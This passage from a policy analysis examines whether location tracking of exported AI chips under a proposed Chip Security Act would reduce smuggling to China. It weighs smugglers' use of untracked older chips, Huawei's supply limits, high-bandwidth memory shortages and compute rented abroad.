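Sellers offered B300s after the remote-access rule took effect, which is some direct evidence that owners will sell. If there were 4,000 of them, as in the earlier example, they amounted to 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.1% of the stock outside the United States and China. Replacing half of the chips smuggled in 2025 would take 24 times that amount.

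### Chips that go silent or send false replies

A smuggler can also keep a new chip off the network. The chip can still do useful work in a closed data centre, but it won't reply to tracking requests from outside. If no rule requires anyone to follow up on a missing reply, the smuggler faces almost no consequences.

Falsifying replies is harder. AI Frontiers notes that if an owner delays a chip's replies, the area where the chip could be becomes suspiciously large, perhaps covering the whole globe. Copying the chip's secret key would be more effective, but the key is inside the processor and difficult to extract. To defend against copied keys, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

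A registry would make it harder to fake replies in bulk, since each reply would have to match the chip's recorded location. IAPS thinks most smugglers without state backing could not then fake replies on a large scale. For ordinary smugglers, keeping chips offline or buying old ones is probably cheaper than faking replies.

### The duty to report

Letting a chip go silent would be much riskier if companies had to report it. The bill's original text, published by the House China Select Committee in 2025, required a licence holder to tell BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place. If a chip simply stopped responding, the company might have had nothing to report. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to require a report whenever, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to rule out that a chip has gone to a country of concern.

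Suppose a company has 1,000 registered chips, of which 2% are normally silent because of faults or maintenance (an invented rate). If faults occur independently, the number of silent chips will usually stay between about 11 and 29. If the company sent 100 chips to China, nearly 120 would be silent, far too many to pass as ordinary faults. If it sent only five, the number of silent chips alone would probably not reveal the smuggling.

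BIS could then ask to see the chips that aren't reporting, which an honest owner could produce even if they were broken. A smuggler would have to explain where the missing chips went. Even if small diversions stayed hidden, a smuggler who took five chips from each owner would need 400 owners to collect 2,000, which would be much slower and riskier than buying them all through one front company.

Some data centres have good reasons to stay offline. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that they could use periodic on-site audits instead. Their owners would then have to let someone count the chips.

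The reporting duty in Huizenga's text has weak points. Commerce "may" include it in the final rule but doesn't have to, and Commerce is left to work out who must report. The single tracking body that CSET wants would settle who must report. Without one, the first buyer could say it had sold the chip, and the second buyer might be a shell company that no longer exists.

If it became risky for smugglers to have chips that didn't reply to location checks, more of them would switch to older chips that aren't expected to reply. A registry could reduce this shift by including older chips. Huizenga's text would let Commerce keep a record of chips' locations and users, and it doesn't clearly limit that record to chips sold after the Act takes effect.

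BIS already requires foreign data centres in one of its pre-approval schemes to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending this requirement to other large owners would make many old chips traceable without new software. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn that a registry of chips resold between third countries would need help from governments that may not give it.

### How much displacement would cancel deterrence?

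Deterrence would not reduce China's computing power if smugglers fully replaced the lost chips with untracked ones. Suppose tracking halved smuggling from its 2025 level, keeping out 240,000 H100-equivalents a year. To replace them, smugglers would need about 96,000 B300s, 240,000 H100s or 750,000 A100s a year, all untracked.

The table shows the share of untracked chips outside the United States and China that owners would have to sell in a year. The last column assumes that without tracking, smuggling would have grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, reaching 3 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and that tracking halved it.

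| Chips still untracked at the end of 2026 | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Share sold to replace 240,000 | Share sold to replace 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 million | 2.4% | 15% |
| Only those over two years old | 1.6 million | 15% | 94% |
| Only those over four years old | 260,000 | 92% | Not enough chips |

The second row is roughly what would remain untracked if every Blackwell chip received an update, and the third if every Hopper chip did too. The match is inexact because Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in 2025, and the world total includes other companies' processors, such as Google's TPUs, which rarely reach resellers. Some owners would also refuse the update, and they are the ones most likely to sell.

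Even so, the rows differ enough that the conclusion does not depend on exact figures. If a mandate ignored chips already abroad, owners could cancel its effect by selling 2% or 3% of them, which is quite plausible at late-2026 prices. If updates reached most Blackwell and Hopper chips, smugglers would have too few untracked ones to replace much of what they had lost.

Tracking would still reduce smuggling if displacement were only partial. If displacement matched the 18% measured for LoJack in Mexico, tracking would keep about 197,000 of the 240,000 H100-equivalents out of China each year. Even at 60% displacement, it would keep out 96,000.

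Older replacement chips would also be less useful to buyers than the same number of H100-equivalents in newer chips. A company that got H100s instead of B300s would need two and a half times as many chips and about 75% more power for the same raw computing, and the disadvantage would be even greater for running AI agents. To replace all the useful computing power that tracking had kept from Chinese companies, smugglers would therefore have to bring in more than one H100-equivalent of older chips for each one lost.

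## Would Chinese buyers switch to domestic chips?

Many would, but Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, already has more orders than it can fill. A company that buys Huawei chips instead of smuggled Nvidia servers would mostly be taking them from another Chinese company. For the next year or two, less smuggling would therefore mean less computing power in China. Higher prices could help domestic output grow later, though shortages of memory and equipment limit Chinese makers more than a lack of money does.

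### What Huawei can supply

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Those 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship this year. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so all Chinese makers together will probably produce around 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

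Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is suited to processing a prompt, and the 950DT to generating the answer, when the processor has to keep fetching data from memory.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit computing (H100 = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | About 2.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB | Up to 144 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
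| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1.6 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |

The Ascend 950DT comes close to the H200 on memory but is only half as fast at arithmetic. At 4-bit precision, which trades accuracy for speed, a B300 is almost seven times as fast as either Ascend chip.

Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together. It already sells a system of 384 chips and plans one of 8,192. But its largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the largest American site.

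Software is a bigger obstacle for companies that train models. DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies have therefore tended to use Ascends for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. A buyer who wanted a smuggled B300 for inference could switch to Huawei fairly easily, but one who wanted it for training would lose much more.

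### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly, limits Huawei's output most. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than ten million stacks. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on that stockpile and on a way of doing without HBM. The last column applies Epoch AI's performance ratings to each chip, and its sum is slightly below 880,000 because of rounding.

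| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C (older) | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei would then need Chinese or smuggled HBM to replace more than a third of its output, or would have to make more chips with slower memory.

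Epoch AI's estimate may include too much Chinese HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If none of the Chinese HBM in the estimate arrived in time, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

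### How a forecast for 2026 turned out

In early 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, or roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made for Chinese front companies.

The forecast was wrong about both main sources of chips. It implied about 480,000 imported H200s, but Beijing has let in only a small fraction of them. It also implied about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's current estimate. Grunewald expected the HBM shortage to limit production, and it did, but Huawei partly avoided the shortage by designing the 950PR to work without HBM.

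These errors largely cancelled out. Huawei's output alone now looks slightly larger than Grunewald's forecast for all sources combined, and well inside the forecast's 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. The Huawei figure is also an estimate, since nobody has published a full count for the year.

### When domestic chips are sold out

In April, Semafor described some of China's biggest technology companies scrambling for Huawei chips. In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

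Prices also suggest a shortage. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent. In November, sellers in Shenzhen were asking about $150,000 per H100-equivalent for B300 servers. Even if the rest of the server doubled the cost of the Ascend, it would cost little more than half as much as the B300 server. Buyers who pay for B300s either cannot get enough Ascends or cannot use them for their work. In late 2025, the smuggled server cost only about $29,000 per H100-equivalent, so buyers had little reason to prefer Huawei.

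Suppose tracking deters some smuggling. The remaining chips become more expensive until domestic makers produce more, buyers give up some purchases, or both. For small changes, the share of the missing computing power that domestic makers replace is

share replaced = sD ÷ (sD + eQ)

Here D is domestic output, Q is domestic output plus smuggled chips, and e is the elasticity of demand used earlier. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which domestic output grows when the price rises by 1%.

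The table assumes that domestic output is 1.1 million H100-equivalents, that smuggling matches Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 480,000, and that tracking deters half of that smuggling. It uses a demand elasticity of 0.5, borrowed from illegal drugs for lack of a better figure.

| Elasticity of supply | Share replaced | H100-equivalents replaced | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output cannot grow) | 0% | 0 | 30% |
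| 0.2 | 22% | 52,000 | 24% |
| 1 | 58% | 140,000 | 13% |

The top row is closest to the situation in late 2026. Individual companies may still switch to Huawei, but China as a whole loses all 240,000 H100-equivalents that tracking keeps out. The other rows probably overstate how much of that loss Huawei chips would replace, because they are calculated as if an Ascend were as useful as a B300 for the same amount of arithmetic.

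### Would higher prices raise output later?

The elasticity of supply should rise over several years, because factories can expand. But the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, is already expanding about as fast as anyone could expect. Epoch AI uses a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase its monthly wafer starts for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. More money would not get CXMT the most advanced chipmaking machines, because US controls keep them out of China.

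The extra money would also be small compared with Chinese state funding. If Huawei sold 1.5 million chips a year at $20,000 each, a 10% price rise would bring in another $3 billion annually. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a single state-backed fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and other advanced technologies.

Smuggled memory could raise output sooner. The location checks described earlier rely on a secret key inside the processor, so they would not detect loose HBM. Replacing 240,000 H100-equivalents would take about 480,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. At the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI uses, that memory would cost about $700 million. B300 servers with the same computing power would cost about $6.6 billion at US prices.

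Huawei would still have to make the processors and assemble the chips, and $15 is a deliberately low price. Smugglers would also need to bring in about six times as much HBM as Epoch AI thinks they are supplying this year, an estimate it calls highly speculative. Still, tracking AI chips while neglecting memory would encourage smugglers to switch from chips to memory.

### Permitted chips that Beijing keeps out

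China could also replace smuggled chips with the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, which Washington already allows it to buy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Beijing was holding back the rest because it did not want to rely more on American technology.

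Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland.

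If tracking halved smuggling from its 2025 level, Beijing could make up for the lost computing power by letting in the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, which have two and a half times as much. This would not be a failure of tracking, because Washington has already decided that China may have H200s, but China would have no less computing power than before.

Chinese companies are also ordering the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. They have ordered more than six million, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). Nvidia can make at most three million for the whole world next year, and it has told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. That gives them a reason to order more than they need, so six million probably overstates demand. Even so, these buyers are clearly not getting all the computing power they want from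 Huawei.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy smuggled servers can rent servers in a foreign data centre, and location checks will not flag the rental. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates that Chinese companies had access to more computing power through such rentals than from any other source.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
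|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The rental estimate is the least certain. It starts from a few known projects, especially a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. By these figures, renting gave China about 56% more computing power than it had inside the country. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, similarly thought that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60%.

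The delay in communicating with data centres abroad seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. In training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building, so a slow link to Beijing matters little. China's limits on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

The November remote-access rule should make renting harder, but tracking could still shift some demand from smuggled chips to whatever rented capacity remains. Washington would gain something from that shift, because it can restrict a data centre in Malaysia through new licensing rules, and suppliers can refuse to sell the operator more chips. Neither option is available for a smuggled server already running in Shenzhen.

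### Success or failure?

Supporters of export controls see a switch to domestic chips as a success, because it leaves China with fewer and weaker chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. This view assumes that shortages of memory and chipmaking equipment will keep limiting Chinese output, however much buyers want to spend.

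Epoch AI's projections mostly support that assumption. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's. Under much more optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Critics see the same switch as a failure because it costs American companies sales and builds up a rival. Nvidia's chief executive argued in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. Huang has also warned that Huawei "has got China covered" if the controls continue, according to ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?*.

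The critics assume that Chinese output will grow quickly if buyers can't get chips elsewhere. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, and forecasts that Chinese AI chips will overcome their constraints in 2027 or 2028.

That growth is a poor guide to the next few years, because much of it depended on foreign parts. A teardown found that Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024, in breach of the controls.

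The critics have a better argument about software. Companies that must use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers. This can happen even while memory is scarce. If tracking pushed a few leading developers to train on Ascends, they might help Huawei more than thousands of ordinary customers would.

The argument about lost sales applies mainly to legal exports. While B300s are scarce worldwide, another buyer will soon take any server that isn't smuggled to China. Nvidia would lose money from better enforcement only if the shortage ended.

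### Growth under Beijing's own policy

Beijing was building a domestic chip industry long before the American export controls of October 2022, though both sides tend to attribute that industry to American policy. China's 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness, and large state investments followed. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator barred leading companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The H200s in Hong Kong are the clearest evidence that Beijing itself favors domestic chips. Washington offered Chinese companies the H200, which was better than any chip they could buy at home, and Beijing kept most of the H200s out to protect domestic suppliers.

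Before the controls, though, Chinese developers mostly ignored their government's preference for domestic chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Nvidia had about 90% of the market, and that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The controls therefore probably did a lot to bring Huawei customers, while Beijing's money and protection would have expanded Huawei's factories anyway.

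Tracking would add little to Chinese chip output at first, though nobody can say exactly how much of today's output each policy caused. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes and is short of memory rather than customers. Epoch AI expects that shortage to ease considerably by 2028, when higher prices could start to raise output more. If the Chip Security Act's basic requirement began only in December 2027, much of the period in which Chinese makers could not replace smuggled chips would already be over.
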